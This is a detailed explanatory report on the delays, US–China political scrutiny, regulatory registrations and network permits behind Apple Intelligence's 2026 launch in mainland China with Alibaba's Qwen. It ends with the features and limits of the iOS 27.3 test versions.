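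If the delay was a bargaining chip, it would lose its purpose once the two sides reached a deal, and approval should follow soon afterwards. If it was due to closer examination, it could continue for as long as American technology remained a sensitive subject in Beijing.

The explanation came from two unnamed people, and the CAC did not confirm it. People close to an application may not know why a regulator is slow. If the two sources worked for one of the companies, they also had a reason to prefer a political explanation to an embarrassing one, such as a model that had failed its tests.

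### Questions from Washington

American officials had begun questioning Apple about the deal before anyone reported a delay in Beijing. The White House and the US House Select Committee on China both raised the deal with Apple executives, three people told The New York Times. The officials wanted to know its terms, what data Apple would share with Alibaba, and whether Apple would make legal commitments to Chinese regulators. Two of the people said that when Apple executives met the House committee in March 2025, they could not answer most of these questions.

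According to the article that ABS News Service reprinted, officials worried that the deal might help Alibaba improve its models, both through the work and through data from iPhone users, and that China's military might later benefit from the improvements. They also worried that the deal would spread chatbots that follow Chinese censorship rules and expose Apple further to Chinese law. Congressional officials were alarmed that Apple had applied to the CAC at all, because they feared Apple might make concessions to get approval.

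Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called Alibaba "a poster child for the Chinese Communist Party's military-civil fusion strategy". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian companies' technology for its armed forces. He also said it was "extremely disturbing" that Apple had not been open about the agreement. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States was in an AI race with China and that American companies should not help Chinese ones "run faster". Apple, Alibaba and the White House did not comment to the newspaper.

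The deal covered iPhones in China, and Krishnamoorthi had spoken of Chinese iPhone users, so 9to5Mac was mistaken when it later wrote that the worry was about US citizens' personal data. How much Alibaba could learn from those users depended on terms that Apple had not disclosed. Apple had reportedly refused to let Baidu save and analyse iPhone users' requests a few months earlier, so it was unlikely to give Alibaba the same data without limits.

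Three years earlier, the US government had pressed Apple into abandoning a plan to buy memory chips from Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese manufacturer. Apple could buy memory chips from other suppliers, but every plausible replacement for Alibaba was another Chinese AI company. Giving up the partnership could have left Apple without AI features in China, which brought in almost a fifth of its sales.

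The Trump administration also discussed putting Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies on a list that would bar them from doing business with American companies, according to the same people. Such a ban could have ended the partnership. Investors took the risk seriously, and Alibaba's shares slumped on 19 May, as Yang reported in *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (2025). But none of the people who described the discussions said that the government had told Apple to stop working with Alibaba.

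### The release of Qwen3 for Apple's chips

On 16 June 2025, less than two weeks after the Financial Times reported that the applications had stalled, Alibaba released versions of its Qwen3 models for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its chips. Several technology sites took the release as a sign that Apple Intelligence would soon launch in China. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* presented the launch as settled, though it said the date was unclear. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, wrote only that the models "could signal" a launch.

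Alibaba published the models in four formats, 4-bit, 6-bit, 8-bit and BF16, which differ in how precisely they store a model's parameters. Four bits can represent 16 values, six bits 64, and eight bits 256. Using fewer bits makes the model smaller but rounds each parameter more coarsely. This rounding is called quantization.

For example, suppose a group of parameters lies between −0.30 and 0.45, and one of them is 0.137. A 4-bit format can represent 16 evenly spaced values in this range, 0.05 apart: −0.30, −0.25, −0.20 and so on up to 0.45. The software has to store 0.137 as the nearest of these, 0.15. With 8 bits, the values are only about 0.003 apart, so the stored number is much closer to the original.

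BF16, short for "brain floating point", uses 16 bits per parameter: one for the sign, eight for the rough size of the number and seven for its digits. This lets it store both very large and very small numbers with similar relative precision. Developers often train and publish models in BF16, and versions in smaller formats are compressed copies.

The table continues the example and adds the memory a model with 4 billion parameters would need. Real 4-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit files are slightly larger because they also store the range of each group.

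| Format | How 0.137 is stored | Memory for 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.1500 | 2 GB |
| 6-bit | 0.1405 | 3 GB |
| 8-bit | 0.1382 | 4 GB |
| BF16 | 0.1367 | 8 GB |

An iPhone 15 Pro has 8 GB of memory for all its tasks, so it could not run this model in BF16, but the 4-bit version might fit. A Mac with much more memory could use the BF16 version and avoid the 4-bit version's rounding errors. Alibaba's team could therefore advertise the release for everything from the Mac Pro to the iPhone. In a post on the Chinese social network RedNote, the team promised both "extreme performance" and "low-power deployment", according to iDrop News' *Apple to Launch Apple Intelligence in China amid US Concerns*.

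The same article called Qwen3 "optimized for the Apple Intelligence framework", which confuses MLX with Apple Intelligence. Any developer can use MLX, and running a model in it does not make that model part of Writing Tools or Siri.

The release also did not remove the known obstacle, because the applications were waiting at the CAC and a new file format could not get them registered. It did not supply a part that Apple was known to lack either, since under the plan Bloomberg had described in February, the phone would run Apple's own models and Alibaba's software would check their answers.

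9to5Mac wrote that the trade dispute no longer appeared to threaten the launch, but its only evidence was the Qwen3 release. There was better evidence against this view. Apple released the first test version of iOS 18.6 the same day, and AppleInsider found no indication that the features were working in China, although a rumour in May had said that this update would bring them.

### Allegations that Alibaba helps China's military

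In the autumn of 2025, American accusations against Alibaba became more specific. They concerned the company as a whole, not its work with Apple.

On 7 October, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told the leaders of the armed services committees in Congress by letter that the Pentagon had concluded that Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD belonged on its list of companies that aid China's military. About three weeks later, Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to a broad trade truce. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) revealed the letter in late November. Alibaba says it has no military ties and builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology.

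A more serious accusation became public in mid-November, when the Financial Times reported that the White House had accused Alibaba, in a national security memo, of giving technical support to Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States. The memo drew on declassified top secret intelligence, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025). It gave no details of the targets, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025).

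The White House also alleged that Alibaba gave the Chinese authorities and armed forces customer data, including IP addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records. If true, this would matter for the Apple deal, because iPhone users' requests would go to Alibaba. The Financial Times could not verify the claims. Alibaba told the news agency AFP that "the assertions and innuendos in the article are completely false", according to TRT World. Alibaba also called the leak a malicious attempt to undermine Trump's trade deal with China.

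John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, treated the report as confirmation of what his committee had long said. In a statement on 17 November, he argued that Chinese law required Alibaba to hand over sensitive customer data (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). He had called in May for American stock exchanges to delist the company. His argument is about what Beijing could force Alibaba to do, so it applies to any Chinese company Apple might have chosen. It does not show that Alibaba did what the memo alleged.

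### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon calls its register of "Chinese military companies" the 1260H list, after the section of a 2021 defence law that requires it. It covers companies that the Chinese armed forces control or that the Pentagon believes contribute to China's defence industry.

On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon sent the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, a new version of its list of companies it says aid China's military. The new version included Alibaba. The Pentagon withdrew it minutes later without explanation, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026), and declined to comment. Trump was then expecting to visit China in April, and the White House may not have wanted to upset the visit. Alibaba did not respond to a question from The National (2026).

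The Pentagon formally added Alibaba to its 1260H list on 8 June 2026. The update added 65 entities (17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries of companies already listed) and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The Pentagon added Baidu at the same time, according to NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD*, so the list now included both companies that Apple had reportedly been working with in China.

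The Pentagon's stated grounds were much less dramatic than the White House memo. It determined that Alibaba was affiliated with MIIT, the ministry that licenses phones to connect to Chinese networks, and "indirectly affiliated" with the Chinese body that supervises state-owned companies. It concluded that these links made Alibaba a contributor to military-civil fusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* summarises these grounds and the lawsuit that followed.

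Alibaba replied that it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" and called the decision "arbitrary and capricious", according to the Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). It sued in a federal court in California on 23 June. Alibaba argued that the Pentagon's decision lacked a factual basis and a fair process, and that the listing was causing it to lose supporters in the United States, as Tang reported in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026).

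Alibaba won a limited victory on 26 October 2026, when the judge temporarily blocked a rule that kept companies out of Pentagon contracts if their lobbyists also worked for Alibaba. The order did not take Alibaba off the list, as Baptista and Chen reported in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (2026). The court will decide separately whether to do so, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). The biotechnology firm WuXi AppTec did better in August, when it persuaded a court to temporarily block its own listing.

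Alibaba was therefore still on the list when it and Apple announced their partnership five days after the ruling. The list did not prevent the partnership because it restricts only the Pentagon's contracts with listed companies and, from 2027, its purchases of their products through other suppliers. These restrictions are much narrower than the ban on doing business that the administration had discussed in 2025. The Pentagon is also unlikely to buy a feature on iPhones sold in mainland China.

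Morningstar quoted an analyst who thought the listing might still deter American investors and corporate partners until the court settled the matter. Apple evidently did not consider that reason enough to withdraw.

### The accidental launch of spring 2026

Apple Intelligence briefly appeared on iPhones in China in the spring of 2026, before the CAC had registered the service. The Next Web and eWeek reported that Apple had not meant to release it.

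The mistake created a legal risk for Apple, but it also showed that the company already had software it could switch on. Unfinished engineering is therefore a weak explanation for the last few months of the delay, although Apple may still have had faults to fix.

The accidental appearance of the features is weaker evidence about 2025, because Apple could have finished the software a year earlier or only the week before. It also does not prove that Qwen was ready to answer requests, because many of the features can run on Apple's own models. The application succeeded that July, but the accident may have slowed it down.

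### How much each cause explains

The missing registration is enough to explain why Apple did not launch, but not why registration took so long. The CAC's normal workload is a poor explanation for that, because dozens of other services were getting through the process while Apple waited.

The trade dispute probably accounts for a good part of the delay in 2025. Two people told the Financial Times so, the timing fits, and the CAC had no deadline to meet. Later events fit less well with the idea that the CAC was using approval as a simple bargaining chip, rewarding or punishing Washington from month to month. Trump and Xi agreed to their truce in late October 2025, but approval took more than eight months after that. It came about five weeks after the Pentagon listed Alibaba, and less than a month after Beijing announced sanctions on 10 American military-related companies.

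Slower review of American companies fits these dates better, since it could have continued after the truce. But the dates do not completely rule out bargaining, because China might have held back the approval for a larger agreement.

Part of the delay may have been unrelated to the United States, because the CAC may have wanted to settle how to handle all on-device phone services before it registered any of them. It first treated these services as a separate group in the notice that registered Apple's, and the national standard's rules for on-device models had taken effect only in November 2025. This explanation is inferred from the dates, but it would explain why Chinese phone makers appeared on the same list as Apple. It would not explain why Apple alone had no AI features to offer in the meantime. Huawei had already built DeepSeek's models into its devices by June 2025, according to Reuters.

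American scrutiny probably did little to delay the launch directly. Officials asked hard questions and Congress objected to the application, but Apple did not withdraw it, and the Pentagon's list did not forbid the deal. The scrutiny may have made Apple more cautious about what it agreed to with Alibaba or the CAC, which could have lengthened the talks. It may also have made Chinese officials warier of an American applicant. There is no direct evidence of either effect.

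Apple's own preparations are the hardest cause to judge. Apple has not disclosed whether officials sent its application back for changes. It is also not known whether the companies changed their design during the wait and had to resubmit parts of it. If the product failed a test in 2025, much of the delay would be due to the product rather than the trade dispute.

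## The approvals of July to October 2026

China's internet regulator, the CAC, registered Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026 and made the registration public on 15 July. On 29 September the industry ministry, MIIT, added the service and two Alibaba models to the permits that let iPhones connect to Chinese networks. News of the permits came out on 14 October, the day Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to launch the service in December.

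### The notice of 15 July

The CAC posted the notice, which consists of one sentence and a table, on its website and WeChat account. The sentence cites the Interim Measures (the 2023 rules on generative AI) and announces the registration of "Apple 智能" and six other services that provide generative AI on phones. All seven registrations are dated 8 July, according to *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026), a post on the Sina news portal.

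| Registered name | Meaning | Phone brand |
|---|---|---|
| Apple 智能 | Apple Intelligence | Apple |
| 华为小艺 AI 大模型 | Huawei Xiaoyi AI model | Huawei |
| AndesGPT 大模型 | AndesGPT model | Oppo |
| vivo 蓝心端侧大模型 | Vivo Lanxin on-device model | Vivo |
| 小米澎湃 AI | Xiaomi Pengpai AI | Xiaomi |
| 盖乐世 AI | Galaxy AI | Samsung |
| 努比亚豆包手机大模型 | Nubia Doubao phone model | ZTE |

Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), 苹果技术开发（上海）有限公司, filed for Apple. Its entry covers use on Apple phones and does not have Qwen in its name, whereas ZTE's entry includes the name of an outside supplier's AI, ByteDance's Doubao.

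Caixin called the notice the first publication of registrations for on-device phone models. The CAC had been publishing lists of registered AI services for years, but 李 noted that none were specifically for phones. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) made the stronger claim that the regulator had never before cleared models made specifically for smartphones.

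Huawei, Vivo and Oppo had already brought their AI to users, according to 新浪网's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026), perhaps under more general registrations. The same article described Apple as the last mainstream brand to complete the process, but all seven entries on the list have the same date. It also said that every mainstream brand now had its "ticket", although Honor, a large Chinese phone maker, is not on the list.

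The phone makers may have had a new reason to register. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, including failure to register models. On 6 July, two days before the date on the seven registrations, it announced that the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. Huawei had added a registration check to its app store. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所), reports these details but does not link the campaign to the phone makers' registrations. Still, the campaign made offering an unregistered service in 2026 riskier than the wording of the rules alone would suggest.

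### What Alibaba and Baidu said

On the day of the notice, Alibaba announced that Qwen would be integrated into Apple Intelligence for users in China on iOS, iPadOS, macOS and visionOS, the Vision Pro headset's operating system. Users would be able to use Qwen to interpret text and images and generate content without switching between apps, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026).

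The statement covered more devices than the registration, which was only for phones, but it gave no launch date. Caixin asked whether Alibaba would supply a model or an application's functions. Alibaba would not confirm either, and Apple did not answer Caixin's questions. Apple would control more of what the user sees if Alibaba supplied only a model, while Alibaba would probably control more if it supplied finished functions.

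Baidu's role was less certain because the information came from unnamed people. One of them told National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) on 15 July that Apple and Baidu would work together mainly on AI search. The work would also help upgrade the Chinese version of Siri, according to the newspaper's *苹果AI完成国内备案，千问、百度各有合作侧重* (2026). One unnamed source told Reuters that Apple's service would use the capabilities of both Baidu's and Alibaba's AI models. The two outlets may have spoken to the same person. Their accounts fit the February 2025 reports that Baidu had lost the main role but kept the search work.

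Many readers learned of the Reuters report through Lovejoy's *Apple reaches agreement with Chinese government on Apple Intelligence rollout*. The headline is misleading because the CAC had announced a registration, not an agreement with Apple. Apple had held Siri AI back from China in June, citing regulatory requirements, and the July notice did not change that, though Lovejoy expected the news to bring the new Siri to China sooner.

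After the July approval, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said the company was taking its first concrete steps towards launching specially adapted features in mainland China, according to InternetUA's *Китай схвалив використання ШІ від Alibaba в iPhone* (2026).

### The guide that Apple deleted

In early August Apple published a Chinese-language guide to connecting Qwen to Siri and Writing Tools on eligible Macs in mainland China, then deleted it without giving a reason. Reuters reported both events on 14 August in an article that AsiaOne republished as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026). Neither Apple nor Alibaba responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

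The guide was better evidence of Apple's plans than any report from an unnamed source, because Apple had written it. It showed Qwen in two of the places where users outside China can use ChatGPT. It did not show that the connection already worked for the public or that Apple had chosen a launch date.

The simplest explanation for the deletion is that Apple published the guide too early. It had made a similar mistake on 31 March, when Apple Intelligence briefly appeared on some Chinese devices. Apple may instead have changed its plans, or a regulator or Alibaba may have objected.

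It is also unclear why the guide was for the Mac. A Mac may have needed fewer approvals, because Alibaba had already registered Qwen as a public service and a computer that connects only through Wi-Fi would probably not need the permit that MIIT requires for phones. This is a guess, and it does not settle whether Apple could offer its own models on a Mac under a registration for phones.

The same Reuters article reported that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's help. A month after the registration, the article's three sources expected Apple Intelligence to launch "in the coming months", after an update to iOS.

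### The network access permits

On 14 October the South China Morning Post reported that MIIT had listed Apple Intelligence and two Alibaba models, Qwen and the image generator Tongyi Wanxiang, on renewed permits for several iPhones. The permits covered phones from the iPhone 15 Pro to the iPhone 18 Pro, as well as Apple's new folding phone, the iPhone Duo, according to Wikitree's *아이폰 접속 허가에 알리바바 큐원 올랐다* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. Tate pointed out that the news came just in time for the Duo's launch.

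The Duo's permit shows the order of events. MIIT gave the phone a trial permit on 2 September and renewed it on 29 September, adding three CAC registration numbers. 金融界's *苹果iPhone Duo国行版完成换证，新增Apple智能、通义万象、通义千问大模型备案编号* (2026) lists them:

| Service | Registration number |
|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 |
| Tongyi Wanxiang | Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024 |
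| Qwen | ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 |

According to a note on the article, AI generated it from other parties' data, which is a reason for caution. But the renewal date and list of phones it gives match those in the summary of the South China Morning Post's report, and its number for Apple matches the one in the July article on Sina.

Each number seems to consist of a place, a name and a date, plus a four-digit serial number in the two newer ones. If so, the date in Apple's number is 16 June 2025, almost 13 months before the CAC completed the registration. That can't be the approval date, so it may be when officials in Shanghai accepted the application or opened a file on it.

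That would be about four months after Apple and Alibaba had reportedly submitted features to the CAC. The first submission may have been preliminary, or officials may have taken that long to give it a number. The date would also be some evidence that Apple did not have to file a new application in 2026, since that would presumably have received a newer number. These inferences depend on reading the digits as a date, which the pattern in the other two numbers supports but does not prove.

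If the numbers contain dates, Qwen was registered in about September 2023 and Wanxiang in about October 2024. Both models were therefore already available to the Chinese public in other products when headlines reported China "approving" them. MIIT then linked them to particular iPhones. It is unclear whether the ministry tested how the models worked on those phones or only recorded the CAC's numbers.

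The permits, as 金融界 describes them, list no number for Baidu. Baidu might not need one if it supplied only search results, but the absence would be harder to explain if one of its generative models were going to answer iPhone users directly. The permits are therefore consistent with the account in which Baidu worked mainly on search, though they do not rule out a larger role later.

### The December date

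Bloomberg reported on 14 October that Apple planned to bring Apple Intelligence to China with iOS 27.3, which it expected to release in December. The launch would include basic features such as photo editing, along with limited tools for generating text. It would leave out Siri AI and the newer version of Genmoji and Image Playground, Apple's app for making pictures. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reproduces a MacRumors summary of the report.

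The image features were missing even though MIIT had just listed an image model, Wanxiang, on the permits. A permit shows only which models Apple may connect to a phone, so it doesn't establish which features Apple will switch on. Apple could have obtained permission for Wanxiang early and kept it for a later update, or planned to use it for something smaller than Image Playground.

The next day in Shanghai, Cook publicly confirmed that Apple Intelligence had approval for China, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

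### Why registration in July did not bring a launch in July

Several outlets indicated in July that registration was not the last step. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) called registration "a key regulatory hurdle", and the Sina article cited people familiar with the matter who said Apple still had to finish adapting and integrating the system.

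According to the MacRumors summary, the July clearance was only initial, and Apple needed more before it could launch for consumers. The permits were one remaining step. The iPhones were already on sale, so their existing permits were enough for the phones. The Duo also had its trial permit before MIIT added the AI services. Apple apparently needed MIIT to update the permits before it could turn on the services, and the ministry did so 83 days after the CAC registration date. No public record shows when Apple applied for the renewal, so it is unclear how much of that time was the ministry's review and how much was Apple's preparation.

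Apple also had engineering work to finish. Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026) reported in July that it still had to deal with the system's reliance on Google's image search and complete other local adaptations. A version that still depended on a blocked Google service was not ready for Chinese users, although an article on Sina took the accidental release in March as proof that the technology was ready and only compliance remained.

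The iOS release schedule probably explains much of the wait after September. If the permits had been the only obstacle, Apple could have launched in early October. Instead, it opened a test version to developers on 4 November, 36 days after MIIT renewed the permits, and planned the public release for December. Apple usually adds large features through numbered updates that developers test first, so missing one update can mean waiting for the next. Apple may also have wanted to have the permits before letting outsiders test the service.

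Apple also needs the Chinese government's approval for continuing updates to the AI models, according to the MacRumors summary. If that includes every substantial change, future models could face similar waits and reach Chinese iPhones well after Apple has finished them, even though the service is already registered.

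## The announcement of 31 October and what the beta contains

Apple announced the Chinese launch on its Chinese newsroom site early on Saturday 31 October 2026, Beijing time, and Alibaba issued its own statement the same morning. It was still Friday in California, so some English-language reports are dated 30 October. Apple's American site lists no news between 27 October and 13 November, so Apple seems to have aimed the announcement at Chinese customers.

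### What the two companies announced

Apple announced the dates of the test and the release, and said it had worked with Alibaba to add Qwen's understanding of text and images to Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *苹果智能将登陆中国* (2026). Apple described Qwen as part of "some" Apple Intelligence experiences and said its own generative models powered the system as a whole. The gadget site 极果 drew attention to this wording in its guide to the announcement, *国行Apple智能来了* (2026).

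Alibaba said more about how people would use Qwen, and two newspapers printed its statement in almost the same words (沈, 2026, *阿里巴巴凌晨重磅官宣：与Apple达成合作，将千问集成至Apple智能*; 徐, 2026, *清晨官宣：阿里巴巴与 Apple 达成合作，将千问集成至 Apple 智能*). It said users decide whether to turn Qwen on, and the phone asks permission before it sends Qwen a question, document or picture. Alibaba also promised not to train its models on the requests or the answers.

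Alibaba had already made the partnership public twice, through Tsai in February 2025 and in its statement of July 2026. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK'd to Launch in China* (2026) reports that, on the day of the July statement, a Baidu representative told the South China Morning Post that Baidu was also developing AI features with Apple, so unnamed sources are not the only evidence of Baidu's involvement.

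Most importantly, Apple itself confirmed the partnership in October. Its only earlier public sign of the partnership was the August guide to using Qwen on a Mac, which it quickly deleted. The two companies also gave a release month for the first time, and Alibaba set out who could use Qwen. Alibaba now offered Qwen only on iOS, whereas the July statement had covered more platforms.

Apple put Qwen in three places on one kind of device, and users can leave it off and still have most of the features. Two broader descriptions of Qwen's role don't fit Apple's account very well. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said Qwen would be "deeply integrated into experiences across the Apple ecosystem", according to China Daily. Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, went further and called Qwen the "primary system-level AI backbone" of Apple's products in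 China, Xinhua reported.

### Which phones and languages

The Chinese version has the same hardware requirements as the version abroad. It runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and later models, the iPhone Air and the folding iPhone Duo. It does not run on the ordinary iPhone 15, which Apple launched at the same time as the 15 Pro.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* that the user must also set both Siri and the phone to English or simplified Chinese. Someone in Guangzhou whose phone is in traditional Chinese, the script used in Hong Kong and Taiwan, would have to change the language first.

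Apple also requires users to sign in to use Qwen, either with a Qwen account or through Apple's own sign-in service. Outside China, people can use ChatGPT in Apple Intelligence without an account.

### Who gets the Chinese version

Under Alibaba's rule, Qwen is available to people who either bought a compatible iPhone in China or have both their device location and Apple Account region set to China. 每经网's *阿里巴巴与Apple达成合作，将千问集成至Apple智能* (2026) repeats this wording.

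ifanr (爱范儿) published a fuller rule, which covers the whole Chinese feature set and not only Qwen. The mainland version applies in any one of these cases:

1. The owner bought the phone in mainland China.
2. The phone is in mainland China, and the billing address of its Apple Account is there too.
3. The phone is in mainland China, and nobody has signed in to an Apple Account on it.

The site did not name its source for these rules. 极果 noted that Apple's announcement did not cover phones from abroad or foreign accounts, so these details are less certain than the list of models.

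An iPhone 18 Pro bought in mainland China gets the mainland version of Apple Intelligence, whichever account its owner uses. According to ifanr, the phone keeps that version abroad, so the owner can't get Siri AI or ChatGPT by flying to Tokyo or opening an American account.

A man in Shenzhen who bought his iPhone in Hong Kong and uses a mainland Apple Account meets the second condition, so he also gets the mainland version, with Qwen. Previously, Apple had been blocking the features on phones like his while they were in the mainland.

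Neither company has explained what happens when he goes back to Hong Kong for a weekend. ifanr wrote that anyone with the mainland version keeps it after crossing the border, but Alibaba's rule depends on the phone's location, which suggests that he could lose Qwen there. He might then get the international version, as a foreign phone outside the mainland did before the update.

The third user is a visitor from Paris with a French phone and account. She meets none of ifanr's conditions, so she should keep the version she has at home, without Qwen. This is an inference, but it fits Apple's existing policy, which let such visitors use Apple Intelligence in China. If she signed out of her account in Shanghai, the third condition would apply and her phone should switch to the mainland version. If she bought a new iPhone there, it would still run the mainland version in Paris.

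These rules apply more widely than the plan Bloomberg reported in February 2025. According to BGR's summary, the Chinese requirements would have applied only to devices bought in China, and people with devices from overseas would have kept the original Apple Intelligence. The man in Shenzhen would then have had ChatGPT or nothing instead of Qwen.

### Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence

Apple released the first beta of iOS 27.3, build 24C5037i, on 3 November US time, which was 4 November in Beijing (Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 Beta and iPadOS 27.3 Beta to Developers [Download]*). APPSO, a sister publication of ifanr, tried it that morning on an iPhone 16 Pro, and DoNews' *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能* reported APPSO's findings.

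Siri shows a band of light around the edge of the screen, and users can type to it as well as speak. It better handles requests that people change mid-sentence. DoNews gives the example of someone who asks for a 7:00 alarm, changes it to 8:30 and adds a label, all in one request. Siri also remembers earlier parts of a conversation, so users do not have to repeat them.

With the user's permission, Siri can pass a question to Qwen and show the answer in its own window. The user can also ask Qwen about a photo, a PDF or a presentation. APPSO found that Siri answered simple questions itself. For shopping, sending a parcel or planning a trip, it could open the Qwen app, which connects to services such as the shopping site Taobao and the courier SF Express. The user then finishes the task in the Qwen app. Siri AI offers much more abroad, where it can act across several apps itself.

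Writing Tools can correct and summarise selected text, including in other companies' apps. It can also make the text friendlier, more formal or shorter, or turn it into key points, a list or a table. These features are Apple's own. Alibaba adds Compose with Qwen (千问创作), which writes from a plain-language instruction and can also make pictures. In DoNews' example, an employee wants to tell the boss that this month's targets are impossible without more staff or less work. Qwen rewrites the complaint as a tactful report that still makes the demand.

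Visual Intelligence opens when the user holds down the camera button. It can also be started from the Action button or Control Centre, which matters for the iPhone 15 Pro because it has no camera button. Under the picture there are three choices:

| Button | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Sends the picture and a question to Qwen | Which dishes on an English menu suit someone who doesn't eat seafood |
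| Translate | Translates the text in view | A road sign or a product label |
| Search | Looks for similar pictures, through Baidu by default | An item the user wants to identify |

Apps that support visual search can add their own results to the last of these. For instance, if the user has installed the shopping app Dewu (得物), its results appear along with Baidu's.

### Translation, photos and summaries

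Live Translation works in text messages, FaceTime and phone calls, but only between certain languages. The other person does not need an iPhone to exchange translated messages. ifanr reported that the feature also works with Android phones, over SMS and its successor, RCS.

For conversations in person, the user needs compatible AirPods as well as a suitable iPhone. 极果 lists the AirPods 5, the AirPods 4 with noise cancellation, the AirPods Pro 2 and later, and the AirPods Max 2. They must have the latest firmware.

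With Clean Up in Photos, users circle an unwanted object, and the app removes it and fills in the background. They can search for photos and videos by describing them. They can also describe a film they would like, and the app makes one from their pictures.

One of DoNews' examples for Genmoji is a panda in glowing sunglasses drinking an iced Americano.

The remaining features mostly help people deal with too much text. 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026) lists the following:

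- **Mail:** The app moves urgent messages to the top, summarises long ones and suggests replies.
- **Notifications:** The phone summarises them and puts the most important first. A new Focus mode, Reduce Interruptions, lets through only those that need attention now.
- **Calls and notes:** The phone can summarise the transcript of a recorded call or of audio in the Notes app.

Before the test opened, 极果 guessed that people would use notification summaries, Live Translation and Clean Up most. It was reasonably less sure about the email features, since they help only people who use Apple's Mail app.

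### How the first test version ran

APPSO noticed that its iPhone 16 Pro became clearly warm at room temperature, especially during long, uninterrupted use of the AI features. The Photos app also crashed occasionally while the testers were using Clean Up. They saw no made-up answers from Apple Intelligence.

These findings are weak evidence about the finished product, because DoNews published them less than six hours after the test version came out and they concern only one phone model. An iPhone often runs warm after a large update, while it downloads files and sorts its owner's photos, so the AI features may not have caused all of the heat, and DoNews gave no temperatures. The lack of invented answers is the weakest of the three findings, since DoNews did not report how many questions the testers asked. The crashes are easier to interpret because they happened during a particular task,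 but Apple has had a month to fix them.

### What is missing

According to MacRumors, as cited by 凤凰网, the update lacks Siri AI, the other features Apple presented in June 2026, and the separate Siri app, where users abroad can type to the new assistant.

Apple appears to be giving Chinese users the original Genmoji and holding back the newer version along with other features. That would explain why Bloomberg reported in October that the launch would lack "the newer version", as cited in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, while two weeks later Apple included Genmoji in its list of features and DoNews described it as part of the test version.

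Bloomberg reported in the same article that Image Playground would be absent. Apple has not said so directly, but the app is missing from every published list of Chinese features, including the short one in TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). Its absence matters less because Compose with Qwen can also make pictures.

Bloomberg also expected the text generation tools to be limited. Alibaba says users can ask Qwen to write on any subject, but nobody has published a test of which subjects it refuses, so it is hard to tell whether Bloomberg was right.

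ifanr argued that Chinese users were not simply getting a two-year-old product, because the models behind the features had improved a great deal since 2024. That is probably true of the quality of the answers. It does not make up for the missing functions, since a better model still can't search a user's messages if Apple has not given it access to them.

### The same gap in Europe

iPhone users in the European Union were also still without Siri AI when the Chinese test began, as Hüber, in *Qwen-Chatbot*, pointed out. But Apple gives a different reason there. It blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their systems to rivals. Apple's *macOS 27* page states that because of this law Apple could not ship Siri AI in the EU with iOS 27 and iPadOS 27.

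For China, Apple has cited regulatory requirements without giving details. The Chinese rules described earlier cover what an AI service may generate and whether officials have registered it, not competitors' access to the iPhone. A settlement with the EU would therefore not make Siri AI available in China. Siri AI gained five more languages in the week of the Chinese announcement, but Constantin noted that it was still unavailable in mainland China.

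### From the first test version to the release candidate

Apple issued new test versions about every two weeks. According to 新浪网, the second arrived on about 17 November and the third on 1 December. The next day, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still gave December as the date of the public release.

On 8 December, Beijing time, Apple issued a release candidate, a version it intends to release to everyone unless testers find a serious fault.

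| Date in Beijing | Version of iOS 27.3 |
|---|---|
| 4 November | First developer test version |
| About 17 November | Second |
| 1 December | Third |
| 8 December | Release candidate |
| Week of 14 December (expected) | Public release |

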